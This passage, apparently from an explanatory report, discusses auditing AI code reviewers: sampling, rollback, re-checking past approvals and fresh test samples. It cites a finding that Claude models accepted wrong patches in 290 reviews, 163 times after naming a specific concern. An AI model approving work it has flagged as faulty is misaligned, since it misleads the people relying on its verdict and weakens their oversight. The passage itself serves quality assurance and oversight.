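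The situation in the last row may be more common than it sounds. Across the settings Shen and colleagues tested, the Claude models accepted a wrong patch in 290 reviews, and in 163 of those they had named a specific functional concern. Lowering a threshold won't help with defects the reviewer doesn't recognise at all, and adding another reviewer of the same kind may not help much. Chang and Zhang calculate that, if the reviewers are interchangeable, one more will add, on average, at most the number of defects that only one reviewer found, divided by the number of reviewers. In their example, that is 90 ÷ 3, or 30 papers, when at least 150 are missing.

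Rolling back the faulty version protects only future work, so the plan should also include running the restored version over everything passed since recall fell, starting with the items that could do the most harm.

The team should write all this down before the first audit, including who has the authority to act and how quickly they must act. Once the results are in, people with a release to ship will be tempted to dismiss missed defects as too minor to count. The team also needs time to prepare, because a rollback requires a previous version that still runs, which a vendor may have retired, and human review requires people with time to do it.

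After a repair, the team needs a new random sample, just as it needs new final cases when a version fails the last test before release. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that merely learning whether a version passed or failed spoils the sample for certifying the next version. The team can add the old sample to the tuning cases.
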